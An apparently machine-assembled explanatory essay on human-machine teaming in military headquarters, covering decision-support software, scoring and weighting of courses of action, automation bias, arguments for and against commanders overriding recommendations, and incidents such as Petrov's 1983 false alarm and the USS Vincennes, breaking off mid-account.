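# Human-machine teaming in military decisions and the human power to override

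## What human-machine teaming means in a military headquarters

In human-machine teaming, people and software share a task, each doing a defined part. In a military headquarters, the software is usually a decision-support system, which analyses data and proposes options or actions. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, defines such systems by their outputs, which are analyses, recommendations and predictions that inform a human decision. The person keeps the formal right to decide, and with it the power to override, meaning to reject or change what the system recommends. This arrangement raises the questions of when a commander should reject the option that scores best, and whether working conditions in a headquarters leave the commander able to do so.

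The idea is older than the current interest in AI. An E-International Relations essay on AI and command (2022) traces the Pentagon's interest in automating parts of command to the 1960s at the latest. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) dates military decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. Newer systems differ mainly in using machine learning and large language models, which can combine many sources of data at once. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that military versions can now help to tell friendly from enemy forces, route units, allocate supplies, direct intelligence collection and set medical priorities, though most are still in research and development.

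### One decision, from order to action

Armies make their larger decisions by a written procedure. The US Army's is the military decision-making process, which has seven steps. Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, still describes it as the main planning process of a division, a formation of several brigades. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015) sets out the steps in order. To illustrate them, suppose that a brigade receives an order to seize a town.

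A commander's staff are the officers who handle intelligence, operations, supply and so on. They first collect maps, orders and current reports and work out how much time they have. Next, in mission analysis, they study the enemy, the ground, the weather and the civilians in the area, list their constraints, write down their assumptions, and propose criteria for judging plans later. Third, they draft several courses of action, which are proposed plans that state which forces do what, where and when.

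In the fourth step, the staff test the draft courses of action, often in a war game with turns of action, reaction and counteraction, in which the intelligence officer plays the enemy. In the fifth, they score each course of action against the criteria and recommend one. In the sixth, the commander decides, and may pick one the staff did not recommend, alter one or reject them all. In the seventh, the staff turn the decision into orders, and units act on them.

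The staff also prepare for decisions that come once the fighting starts. They mark decision points, moments when they expect the commander to have to choose, and write down the conditions and the response in advance. In an example from the U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), a reference guide for staff officers, if the enemy breaks through a certain line and the first battalion is at 60 per cent of its combat power, the brigade commits its reserve to that battalion's area.

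Staff now use software in most of these steps. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, sort its functions into describing, predicting and recommending, and note that one system may do any or all of them. During mission analysis, software filters and flags reports and forecasts where enemy troops may move. The Maven Smart System, which US forces use to identify targets, does some of this work. Planning suites let staff build courses of action on a live map. AFCEA, a defence electronics association, describes one such product, Joint Planning Services. Other programs draft the courses of action themselves, as in recent US Air Force trials.

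Some of this software is ordinary. According to the U.S. Army guide, staffs commonly use a calculator in the war game to estimate relative strength and casualties from each side's combat power. Leaders then adjust the estimates for morale and the environment. They have no calculator for the effects on the population and rely on judgement and experience alone.

It is harder to say how far newer tools have spread. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes Agent Network, a Pentagon system launched in June 2026 that scans intelligence and operational data and produces options for commanders within seconds, while people still select the targets. Siegel, in *Army Pioneers Use of Generative AI "Data Minutes" for Multi-Domain Missions*, reports a Pentagon official's figure of about 1.42 million additional AI users in a year. Yet Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, writes that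 anyone looking at Pentagon staff work would not know that a revolution in office automation was under way. These accounts can all be true, because a count of users is weak evidence of how many decisions the tools affect, and an operational headquarters may adopt them sooner than an office in Washington.

### How software arrives at a recommendation

A small example with no shooting in it shows the mechanics. A supply officer must send a convoy of trucks to a forward camp and has three roads to choose from. The software starts with data: road surveys, weather reports, records of past journeys. A model, here a set of formulas fitted to those records, turns the data into two estimates for each road, the travel time *t* in hours and the probability *p* that the convoy gets stuck. Constraints remove options that nobody may choose, such as a road with a bridge too weak for the trucks. An objective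 function, the numerical score that the software tries to make as high as possible, then combines the two estimates:

score = −(*t* + *λp*)

The score has a minus sign because delay and risk are both bad. The number *λ* (lambda) is how many hours of delay a stuck convoy counts for. If *λ* is 10, a one-in-ten chance of getting stuck weighs as much as one extra hour on the road. The software scores every road and sorts the results.

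| Road | Hours | Chance of getting stuck | Score, *λ* = 10 | Score, *λ* = 20 | Score, *λ* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 2.0 | 10% | **−3.0** | −4.0 | −8.0 |
| Hill road | 3.0 | 4% | −3.4 | **−3.8** | −5.4 |
| Valley track | 4.5 | 1% | −4.6 | −4.7 | **−5.1** |

The road at the top of the list is the optimal recommendation, meaning that it scores best on the objective function given the data the system holds. Changing *λ* can change which road is best, even if the roads stay the same. The highway ranks first when *λ* is below about 17 hours, the hill road when it is between 17 and 50, and the valley track when it is above 50. Surveying the roads cannot determine the right *λ*, because it depends on how badly the camp needs the supplies and how well the brigade could cope with stranded trucks. Someone has to choose *λ*, and it may have been a programmer years ago.

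Constraints can matter just as much. Suppose the officer enters a rule that the convoy must arrive within four hours. The software removes the valley track before scoring the routes, and at *λ* = 60 it recommends the hill road. If the list shows only the remaining routes, the officer will not learn that a safer one missed the deadline by half an hour.

Human staffs do a version of this arithmetic by hand. In the fifth step of the planning process, they often produce a decision matrix, a table with a column for each course of action and a row for each criterion, and add up the scores. The U.S. Army guide lists several ways of scoring, states that none is best, and allows planners to give some criteria more weight if the commander wants that. It also describes a flaw in the common method of rating every criterion from 1 to 10 and adding the ratings. If the criteria include fuel used and casualties,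 this method can treat one gallon of fuel as equal to one casualty. The problem with weights therefore predates machine learning. An advantage of a paper matrix is that the commander can see the rows and ask about them, and the guide tells staffs to remind the commander of the definitions and show the raw figures.

A battle plan has too many possible versions for software to score them all, so it has to search. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) describes a program that looks for alternatives during a ground battle by moving step by step towards better starting configurations. The paper suggests that in some cases the program could run as an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any moment with a usable answer and gives better answers the longer it runs. The best option it has found when stopped may not be the best that exists.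 The paper leaves open how to group the results so that they help a commander, and how the commander and the system should interact.

### In the loop, on the loop, and the autonomous weapon

A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a supervising person stops it. If the system plans to send out trucks and the person does nothing, the trucks stay parked in the first arrangement and leave in the second.

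An autonomous weapon, as Blanchard and Bruun define it, can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. An operator may be on the loop, watching the weapon and able to stop it, but the weapon can work without one. A decision-support system only passes information or a proposal to a person. Wolf, in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, includes a human in the loop in the definition of such a system, which may propose a person as a target but leaves the final decision to a human operator.

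An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant therefore attacks unless something intervenes, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if somebody believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that safeguards for decision support have to focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the system's output. They add that autonomous weapons carry out attacks, while decision-support systems can also be used beforehand to help draw up the target list and afterwards to help assess the damage.

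The line between the two categories is less firm in practice than in the definitions. The US Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages by itself. The same system can therefore fall into either category depending on its settings, the rules of engagement and the orders of the day. A person also counts as "in the loop" regardless of how carefully they look before approving, even if they click through a hundred proposals in an hour.

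### Why the choice begins before the commander chooses

E-International Relations argues that a decision is the output of a process, and that whatever takes part in the process shapes the output before the commander accepts or rejects a recommendation. On this view, a commander may keep the final say and still have lost a good deal of control. Debates about human control tend instead to treat the decision as the single moment when the commander says yes or no.

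The seven steps show how that could happen. Suppose that during mission analysis a filter gives low priority to a report that refugees are gathering on the road into the town, and no officer reads it. The staff have no reason to draft a plan that avoids the road. The war game contains no refugees, and the decision matrix has no row for them. The commander can still reject the recommended plan but has no grounds to do so, because it looks sound on everything in the briefing. Blanchard and Bruun make the same point about targeting, where software that ranks targets influences which ones the user sees and concentrates on.

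Leaving an option out can even change the order of those that remain. One scoring method in the U.S. Army guide gives the worst option on each criterion 0 points, the best 100, and the rest a proportional score in between. With time and risk counting equally, the hill road scores about 127 points and the other two roads score 100 each. If the valley track is left out, the highway and the hill road tie at 100.

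Human staffs also narrow the commander's choice. In *Risk-Decision Methodology* (2025), Brender, a retired major who has taught the planning process, describes staffs that habitually produce one course of action to order "with two throwaways". Harrell reports that divisions in exercises often draft a plan and go straight to targeting, skipping the analysis step. The Center for Army Lessons Learned, writing about staffs working by hand, warns that early errors cause more and more trouble as planning goes on. Software might widen the choice, since one purpose of these systems is to show commanders more options than a tired staff would produce. But a human staff can come to know its commander in a way that is hard to build into a program. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025) observes that the best staffs absorb their commander's style and needs over time. Such staffs may therefore learn which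 odd report the commander would want to read.

Time also limits the commander's power to reject plans. If the commander turns down every course of action, the staff must start drafting again. The U.S. Army guide allows a moderately trained staff 30 to 45 minutes to set up a war game, the same again for the first turn, and 30 minutes for each later turn. War-gaming three plans for three turns each would take between six and seven and a half hours, and the staff would still have to compare them. A commander who has to attack at dawn may accept a plan that seems wrong because there is no time to make another. Fast drafting software could help because a new set of options would take only minutes to produce, provided the new set does not have the same fault as the old one.

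Decision points raise a similar problem during the battle. If software tracks whether the first battalion has fallen to 60 per cent of its combat power, its estimate determines when the commander learns that a decision is due. If the estimate stays too high, the software does not prompt the commander to decide whether to commit the reserve.

### Relying on the system too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants. Kahn and colleagues divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when the supply officer sees no warning on the screen and does not ask about flooding. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong guidance, as when the officer sends the convoy down the recommended road after a driver has radioed that it is under water.

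Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. For example, an officer might ignore the routing software for a month because it was wrong once, even though the officer's own guesses strand more trucks. Calibrated reliance means following a system when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong.

Whether an override was a good decision therefore depends on how reliable the system is at that kind of task, how reliable the officer is, and what information the officer had at the time that the system lacked. The outcome alone doesn't show this, because luck can make a good override fail or a careless one succeed.

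## Why the best-scoring option may be the wrong order

The case for overriding software draws heavily on an argument from economics. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from available information, so it includes both recognising a tank in a photograph and forecasting where the tank will go. Judgement means deciding what is valuable and how valuable it is. Machine learning has made prediction cheaper, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to raise the value of data and judgement, just as cheaper bread makes people want more butter.

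Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, uses the choice to take an umbrella to show how a prediction differs from a decision. A weather program can estimate the chance of rain, but the choice also depends on how much a person minds getting wet and how much they mind carrying the umbrella.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, put this formally. A person picks an action *x* without knowing the state of the world *θ*, and gets a payoff *u*(*x*, *θ*). A prediction is a signal *s* that makes some states more likely than others. The best action has the highest average payoff given the signal:

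choose *x* to maximise E[*u*(*x*, *θ*) | *s*]

Standard decision theory assumes that the utility function *u* is known. Agrawal and colleagues ask how people come to know it, and they call the effort this takes judgement. Their example is a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank is sure whether the payment is genuine, the choice is easy. If it is unsure, it needs to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief, and a better fraud detector won't provide that information.

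In the model, better prediction can also call for more judgement. Without a forecast, people have to do the same thing in every state, so they pick something that works tolerably on average. With a forecast, they can respond to each state differently, but then they need to know the payoffs in each. Agrawal and colleagues add that prediction and judgement support each other only if judgement is not too difficult. Goldfarb and Lindsay's main point is that judgement in war is very difficult, so the economic model supports their military conclusion less than it first seems to.

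They sort military tasks by how much data exists and how hard the judgement is.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgement** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | Human-machine teaming (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

A headquarters planning a battle has plenty of reports, but they may lose their relevance when the mission changes. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) think that a person has to notice when this happens, and they conclude that heavier use of AI makes people more important in war.

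Lindsay's 2023 article compares war with eight conditions under which machine learning works well, listed by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. The conditions include clear goals, many past examples, no long chains of reasoning that rest on common sense, no need to explain the decision, and a pattern that does not change quickly. War fits most of them poorly, though Lindsay grants that commanders tolerate a fair amount of error. He also points out that if AI speeds up war, the pattern will change faster, which removes a condition AI depends on.

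Part of this argument is out of date, because language models now reason at length and explain their answers on request, although an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The case for overriding rests mostly on the shortage of examples and on shifting war aims, which depend less on the state of the technology. It is still an argument from principle, so it does not establish how often a commander's judgement improves on a program's ranking.

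### War serves a policy that can change

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought in the Napoleonic Wars, made the political version of this argument long before computers. His *On War* holds that the object of a war varies as much as the political object behind it. The Strategy Bridge's *Logic and Grammar* (2020) discusses his remark that war has its own grammar but not its own logic. The grammar is the craft of fighting, such as how to cross a river under fire. The logic is the reason for crossing at all, and it comes from policy.

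Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, finds three definitions of war in Clausewitz's first book: a duel in which each side tries to disarm the other, a continuation of politics, and an unstable mixture of government strategy, military management of violence and popular passion. Lindsay complains that accounts of military AI often consider only the first. A program that ranks plans by ground gained and soldiers lost also leaves out the other two.

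Suppose the brigade still has its order to seize the town. At noon the government opens talks with a neighbouring state that has close ties to the townspeople, and the government now wants no fighting in the streets for two days. Every estimate in the planning software may be accurate, and the top plan may be an excellent way to seize the town, but the government no longer wants the brigade to carry it out.

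Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, writes that under British targeting doctrine a legal adviser considers whether a strike could comply with international law, and a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out. A lawful strike can anger a third party whose support a settlement will need, split a coalition, or lead local people to stop supplying an army with intelligence. Summers thinks no fixed rule settles whether to carry out a lawful strike.

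A Military Strategy Magazine article on Clausewitz notes that policy can change a war's aims and determine when it is no longer worth fighting, but that policy's authority is not absolute, because a government that resorts to force also accepts the demands of fighting. A plan that suits the negotiators but gets the brigade surrounded doesn't help them. The American Interest's *A Clausewitz for Every Season* (2007) argues that American strategists had an interest in exaggerating how much Clausewitz cared about war and policy. The argument for overriding doesn't depend on his authority, only on the fact that governments change their minds during wars.

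A bigger difficulty is that the brigade commander does not make policy. An officer who rejects a plan "for political reasons" may be carrying out the government's new wishes or substituting personal ones. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to push political judgement down to junior personnel, and they warn that this could lead to second-guessing and manipulation. If the ministry can enter its new priority into the planning software, its plans may even fit policy better than those of a commander who has not heard about the change. Political reasons therefore justify an override only when the commander knows something about the government's aims that the software does not reflect.

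In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) use another of Clausewitz's ideas, *coup d'œil*, the ability to take in a confused situation quickly and see what matters in it. They argue that officers develop this ability by making decisions themselves, and that relying on recommendations gradually weakens it. They also warn that a system's design can contain political choices that the commander cannot see. The first claim is plausible, since people usually get better at what they practise. It is harder to know before a battle which commanders have *coup d'œil*, because people tend to credit a general with it after a bold decision works, but not an equally confident general who lost.

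### Someone has to answer for the choice

The moral ground is that some of the things at stake have no common unit. Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if its planners expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can forecast how many civilians a plan would endanger and how many hours it would save, but it needs a weight like the convoy's *λ* to add the two together. Whatever the law requires in detail, someone has to choose that weight or refuse to choose one. Lindsay calls deciding "what is worth killing and dying for" the pinnacle of judgement in security strategy, and he says AI cannot do it.

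Mercy means holding back when the rules would allow an attack. Suppose a commander sees thirty enemy conscripts retreating across a field, out of ammunition. They have not surrendered, so they may still be lawful targets, and the software counts them as combat power that could return tomorrow. The commander lets them go. Programmers could give every plan a bonus for sparing retreating soldiers, but that would make leniency a general policy, which the enemy could learn and exploit. The commander's reason may apply only to these men on this day. But the same discretion allows a vindictive commander to be harsher than the software, so the conscripts' survival depends on whose sector they are in.

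The argument from responsibility starts from the premise that killing in war needs a justification, and that somebody must be able to give it and face consequences if it is bad. Software can output reasons, but it cannot face consequences such as a court-martial or the loss of rank or office. So a person must take the decision as their own, which requires understanding the reasons for it and being able to refuse.

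Armies already work on something like this principle. Lindsay's 2023 article points out that commanders press subordinates to explain themselves, staff officers must give evidence for their assessments, and a controversial decision may end in a court martial. Goldfarb and Lindsay fear that AI will weaken these habits. They suggest that as judgement spreads across more people inside and outside the armed forces, responsibility becomes so widely shared that nobody is responsible.

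### The opponent reacts

An enemy may well block a road because routing software has recommended it. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) quotes Clausewitz's observation that in war the will acts on "an animate object that reacts". Goldfarb and Lindsay apply this to AI, arguing that if a system becomes good at solving a certain problem, a clever opponent will change the problem, for instance with new tactics, false data, or targets that would cause an outcry if struck. The economic model has no such opponent. Agrawal and colleagues note that it contains a single decision-maker and leave the interaction of several to later research.

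The computer scientist David Parnas made a related point in the 1980s, as Lindsay recounts in the 2023 article. Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's project to shoot down Soviet missiles. He argued that nobody could write the fire-control software without making assumptions about enemy weapons, and that the enemy could change some of those weapons on the day of battle. Navy programmers sometimes flew out to ships to fix faulty code, but there would be no time for that in a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes. A ground campaign lasts longer, so people can fix the software between battles, though perhaps not during one.

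Opponents also read an army's choices as messages. Lindsay's 2024 paper explains this with the bargaining model of war. When two states dispute a territory, there is usually some deal that each would prefer to fighting, because war would harm both. They may still fight because neither can tell how strong or determined the other is, and each has a reason to exaggerate. A state can make its threats more believable by accepting a loss or risk, such as stationing its own soldiers where an attack would kill them.

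An objective function that only penalises casualties will rank that deployment low, even though the soldiers' exposure is what makes the threat credible. Lindsay adds that an enemy facing machines cannot tell whether the other side chose them because they work well or because it fears losses. The enemy may then test the other side's resolve in another way, such as by attacking civilians. He cites research by Gartzke and Walsh on drone strikes in Pakistan, which found that militants attacked civilians more after strikes. He describes the finding as consistent with this mechanism, but it does not prove it, since militants may have had other reasons.

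All of this can be modelled in principle. Staffs already war-game the enemy's replies, and software can search for plans that hold up against many of them. It will do worse with replies that its designers did not anticipate and its data do not contain, though a human staff may not think of them either.

### Two plans and a wider war

In a hypothetical example, planning software scores plans on ground gained, losses, time and supplies, and gives plan A 85 points and plan B 70. Only plan A includes a strike on a depot near the border of a third state. The score does not account for the possibility that the third state joins the war.

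A staff officer adds one. She counts a wider war as a cost of 1,000 points, and she puts its probability at 3% under plan A and 0.2% under plan B. The expected cost is the probability multiplied by 1,000:

plan A: 85 − (0.03 × 1,000) = 85 − 30 = 55

plan B: 70 − (0.002 × 1,000) = 70 − 2 = 68

Plan B now ranks first. Plan A began with a 15-point lead, but it loses points equal to its extra risk multiplied by 1,000. Plan B therefore overtakes it when that extra risk exceeds 1.5 percentage points, and here it is 2.8 percentage points.

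| Number | Kind | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 3% and 0.2% | Prediction | Estimates by analysts, software or both |
| 1,000 points | Judgement | Someone's view of how bad a wider war would be |
| 85 and 70 points | Both | Forecasts of gains and losses, multiplied by weights that someone chose |
| 1.5 percentage points | Arithmetic | The 15-point lead divided by 1,000 |

Anyone who disagrees with the officer can now say which number they dispute. An analyst with better information about the third state may dispute a fact and put the risk under plan A at 1%. With the other numbers unchanged, A would score 75 and stay ahead. A minister might accept the officer's probabilities but dispute how much a wider war matters. That judgment is probably one for a minister and not for a staff officer. If the minister counted a wider war as 500 points, A would lead by 70 to 69, and the ranking would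 change once the figure passed about 536.

The probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, cited in a War on the Rocks article, judged that predicting social outcomes is among the hardest tasks for AI and that AI did little better at it than simple statistics. Newer systems may do better, but wars rarely widen and there are few comparable cases to learn from. If each such operation carried a 3% risk of a wider war, an army could carry out 50 of them and still have more than a one-in-five chance of seeing no wider war. A clean record would therefore do little to show whether the risk was 3%, at which the officer should switch to plan B, or 1%, at which she should not.

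A missing term can also count against the cautious plan. Plan B is slower, and the extra week might give the third state time to mobilise. If that raises the risk of plan B to 2.5%, B's score falls to 45 and plan A is ahead again. Someone who looks for dangers only in the top-ranked option will tend to find reasons to reject it.

The method is also easy to abuse. An officer who dislikes plan A can raise the penalty for a wider war to 10,000 points. Plan A then loses if it adds 0.15 percentage points to the risk of that war, a difference too small for anyone to measure. Writing the numbers down lets the commander ask why the penalty went up tenfold, though it does not prevent the abuse.

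### If a person can use a cue, a model can too

Santoro's essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, is perhaps the best statement of the opposing case. He describes a combat zone where intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. Most white vans are harmless, so soldiers look at how a van moves, when it appears and how close it comes to known threats. Santoro disputes the common claim that only a person on the spot can weigh such cues. He argues that if the cues are systematic enough to guide a person, programmers can in principle put them in a model. If they are not, the person is relying on intuition, and he sees little reason to trust intuition with people's lives.

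The best-scoring option may be the wrong order because the program's data lack a relevant fact. A liaison officer may have heard an hour ago that an ally will leave the coalition if a particular depot burns. The program could easily use that fact, but nobody has entered it. Even with better data, only the prediction improves. A perfect estimate of the chance that a van carries explosives doesn't determine how much risk to civilians is acceptable.

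Both answers have limits. The first is partly an objection about data entry, and it weakens as armies connect more reports to the software. The second assumes that judgement has to stay outside the machine, which Agrawal and colleagues do not claim. They accept that people can encode judgement once they know what they want in each situation, and they explain self-driving cars this way. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tried something similar for medical triage.

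Santoro also challenges the common assumption that people should handle the most unusual cases. If a situation is so unusual that a model trained on extensive data fails, he sees little reason to expect a tired operator to manage. Agrawal and colleagues give him some support. When nobody knows the best action, people fall back on a default that works tolerably on average, and a machine can apply a default as well as a person can. They suggest, in what they call speculation, that the most complex tasks might therefore be more open to automation, and that human judgement might be most useful in moderately rare situations.

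A person needs some advantage over the system to justify an override, so novelty alone isn't a good reason. Santoro's conclusion allows for this, because he rejects overrides by an operator under extreme time pressure "with no more information than the system itself possesses". The liaison officer does have more information, and so does a commander who has just heard from the ministry.

### Stress, and the cost of waiting

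People under fire are often frightened and short of sleep, and two units may treat the same van differently. Santoro concludes that the last moment before an attack is the worst place to put the main safeguard. Advocates of human judgement concede much of this. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* calls human decision-making far from perfect and claims only that people have a "sporting chance" of sound political and ethical judgement in the confusion of war. Goldfarb and Lindsay write that judgement is hard, and harder when lives are at stake. Their economic argument implies that judgement will become more valuable, but not that officers have enough of it.

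The best reply, though weaker than it sounds, is that Santoro's argument concerns a soldier with seconds to decide, while a commander choosing between plan A and plan B may have hours, a staff, and a telephone. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who distrusted a missile warning in 1983, had only minutes, but one good decision under pressure is little evidence of how people usually perform. Staffs with more time still get exhausted in a long campaign. And if software cuts planning from a day to ten minutes, commanders probably won't spend the rest of the day reflecting, since the software's main attraction is speed.

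Delay can also kill people. While the staff discuss the third state, the enemy may be shelling a battalion that plan A would relieve. The two-plan example gives a rough way to weigh this. Suppose a review would certainly find the missing term, but the lost time would take 5 points off whichever plan the brigade then carries out. If the term is missing, the review moves the brigade from a plan worth 55 points to one worth 68, a gain of 13 before subtracting the 5 for delay. The review is therefore worth doing only if the chance that the software has left out something like this is above 5 ÷ 13, or about 38%. If plan A carried a 10% risk of a wider war, its revised score would be −15, the gain would be 83 points, and a chance of just over 6% would justify the review.

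This suggests taking time to check decisions that could go disastrously wrong and accepting the system's recommendation on routine ones. An army could apply such a rule without slowing everything down. But nobody knows in advance how likely an omission is, and it is hard to estimate how often a system overlooks things nobody has thought of. A commander who always stops to check also loses the 5 points every time, including the many times the recommendation was fine.

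### If the objective is wrong, correct it

If the objective function leaves out the third state, the sensible response might be to add it. The software will then rank plan B first, and nobody will have to override it. On this view, critics are using a badly specified program to argue against optimisation in general.

Santoro makes a version of this argument about targeting. Any rule for attacking white vans will miss some threats and hit some innocent people, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. He thinks doctrine, the rules of engagement and accountable officials should set the balance before the fighting starts, because operators in a hurry will weigh the errors inconsistently. People would then make this choice during design and monitor the system in use for signs of general failure, such as attacks that drift from the expected pattern.

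This objection is often right. When there is time and someone can state what the scoring function is missing, correcting the function is better than rejecting its result. The correction leaves a record that others can examine, and it fixes the fault for the next brigade too, which overriding on a hunch does not.

It does assume that someone notices the fault before the order goes out. The staff officer in the example could notice it only because she had an independent view of the situation. People may also have reasons to revise the function during a war, after its designers have finished their work, because governments' aims and enemies' methods change. And some concerns are hard to express as a number. A commander may be sure that shelling a shrine would be a mistake without being able to say whether the function should deduct 200 points for it or 2,000.

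That last reply is the weakest. A commander who rejects the plan has in effect decided that the shrine matters more than the difference in score, which implies at least a minimum value for the shrine. A commander who protects one shrine and shells the next may have seen a real difference between them or may just be inconsistent, and an outsider would struggle to tell which. Still, people can be right about a comparison without an exact scale. It seems reasonable to let the commander reject the plan and explain why, and then to see if the explanation can become a rule.

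### If the model left nothing out

People in this debate often fail to separate the claim that the model omits something, such as the third state, a change of policy or an enemy trick, from the claim that a person must decide even if the model is complete.

The first claim is about accuracy. It can be true of one system and false of another, and better data or a better objective function can make it false. The objections about cues, stress and correctable objectives all apply to it. It also doesn't strictly require a human, because if the problem is a missing term, a second program might find it.

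The second claim can be tested with a case in which the planning software includes the third state, the ministry's latest wishes, and weights that the government has publicly approved. It ranks plan B first, and every competent officer agrees. A commander could not be expected to choose better, so if a commander should still decide, the reason must be the argument from responsibility or a belief that people should not die by a decision no human made, however accurate the software is.

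Santoro challenges the argument from responsibility. Military law already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and he proposes applying the same distinctions to everyone who designs, buys, tests or deploys a system. An engineer who ignored a known fault or an official who skipped the checks would bear more blame than one who followed sound procedures. Commanders are already responsible for things that happen when they are not watching, as when an artillery officer approves a fire plan in the evening and the shells land at dawn.

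This weakens the step from "somebody must answer" to "somebody must decide each time". A general could take responsibility for a set of weights and let software apply them. The proposal works best when something went wrong because someone was careless, and less well when everyone followed the procedures and the strike still killed a family. Each person can then truthfully say that they did their part properly, and no one chose that strike. The same can happen after an honest human mistake, but then at least an officer made the choice and can explain it to the survivors and to a court. Reasonable people differ on how much that matters morally.

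The second claim, that a person must make the decision, also supports less than its defenders sometimes suppose. A commander could meet that requirement while accepting every recommendation for a year, and would still need a reason to think a particular plan was worse than an alternative before rejecting it. But accepting a plan counts as a decision only if the commander could have refused it. An army that believes the second claim therefore has to show its commanders the reasons behind the ranking and give them enough time to reject the recommended plan, even if it expects them to agree nearly every time.

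## Four incidents in which people checked, rejected or followed a machine

Writers on human control of weapons often cite the same few cases. Three come from air and missile defence, where people have minutes or seconds to decide: a Soviet officer who disbelieved a missile warning in 1983, an American cruiser that shot down an airliner in 1988, and Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003. A newer case, from spring 2026, concerns an intelligence report about a Chinese ship. In each case, someone had to decide how far to believe a machine's output with lives at stake. None of the cases involved software that ranks battle plans, so they bear only indirectly on a commander choosing between plans.

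### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites, which detected the heat of rocket engines. The computer reported that an American missile had taken off, then four more, and rated the warning at the highest level of reliability.

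Petrov knew things that the computer did not use. A nuclear first strike is meant to destroy the other side's weapons before it can fire them, and the Soviet Union had well over a thousand land-based missiles, so an attack with five made little sense. He also knew that the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. He told the BBC in 2013 that other operators had said they saw no missiles, but that the rules required him to go by the computer. Ground radar could not confirm or refute the warning until some minutes later, when any missiles would have risen above the horizon.

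A missile from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and the Soviet leadership needed most of that time to decide on a response, which left Petrov a few minutes to assess the warning. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, says that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors. In Petrov's own account, however, he telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction, so he did tell his superiors that he judged the warning to be false.

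No missiles arrived. Soviet investigators traced the warning to sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov received a reprimand for failing to fill in his log, and the public did not learn of the incident until the 1990s. Keating notes that people sometimes credit him with saving the world. That is possible but hard to establish, because his superiors might have waited for the radar before acting.

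Some invented numbers illustrate why the count of missiles mattered. Suppose that the chance of an American attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000, that the satellites never miss a real attack, and that they raise a false alarm on one night in 1,000. False alarms would then outnumber real ones by about 100 to 1, so an alarm would have roughly a 1% chance of being real. Suppose also that one real attack in twenty would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. Seeing so few missiles would then lower the chance that the alarm was real about tenfold, to about 0.1%.

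The decision was harder than it looks, because the chance that the alarm was real depends heavily on how likely an attack already was before the alarm. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were very bad. If the chance of an attack that night was 1 in 1,000, the alarm alone would raise it to about even, and the small number of missiles would bring it back down to about 9%. Petrov told the BBC that he had never been certain and later thought the odds had been 50-50. His inference was also open to challenge, since a small opening salvo against leaders or radars was conceivable. He was probably right to think the alarm more likely false than real, but whether to report a malfunction when there is a 9% chance of a nuclear attack is a matter of judgement in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense.

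Santoro's point about cues also applies here. Programmers could have written a rule that marks a warning of five missiles as doubtful until radar confirms it, but they did not, and Petrov applied that rule himself.

### USS Vincennes and what its displays showed

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and displays that tracks many aircraft at once. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) consists of an inquiry by Rear Admiral William Fogarty and separate reviews of it by General George Crist, head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

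Aegis measured the airliner's movements accurately, and its recordings show a steady climb, but it did not identify the type of aircraft. Crowe wrote that nobody had advertised it as able to do so and that identification still depended on human judgement.

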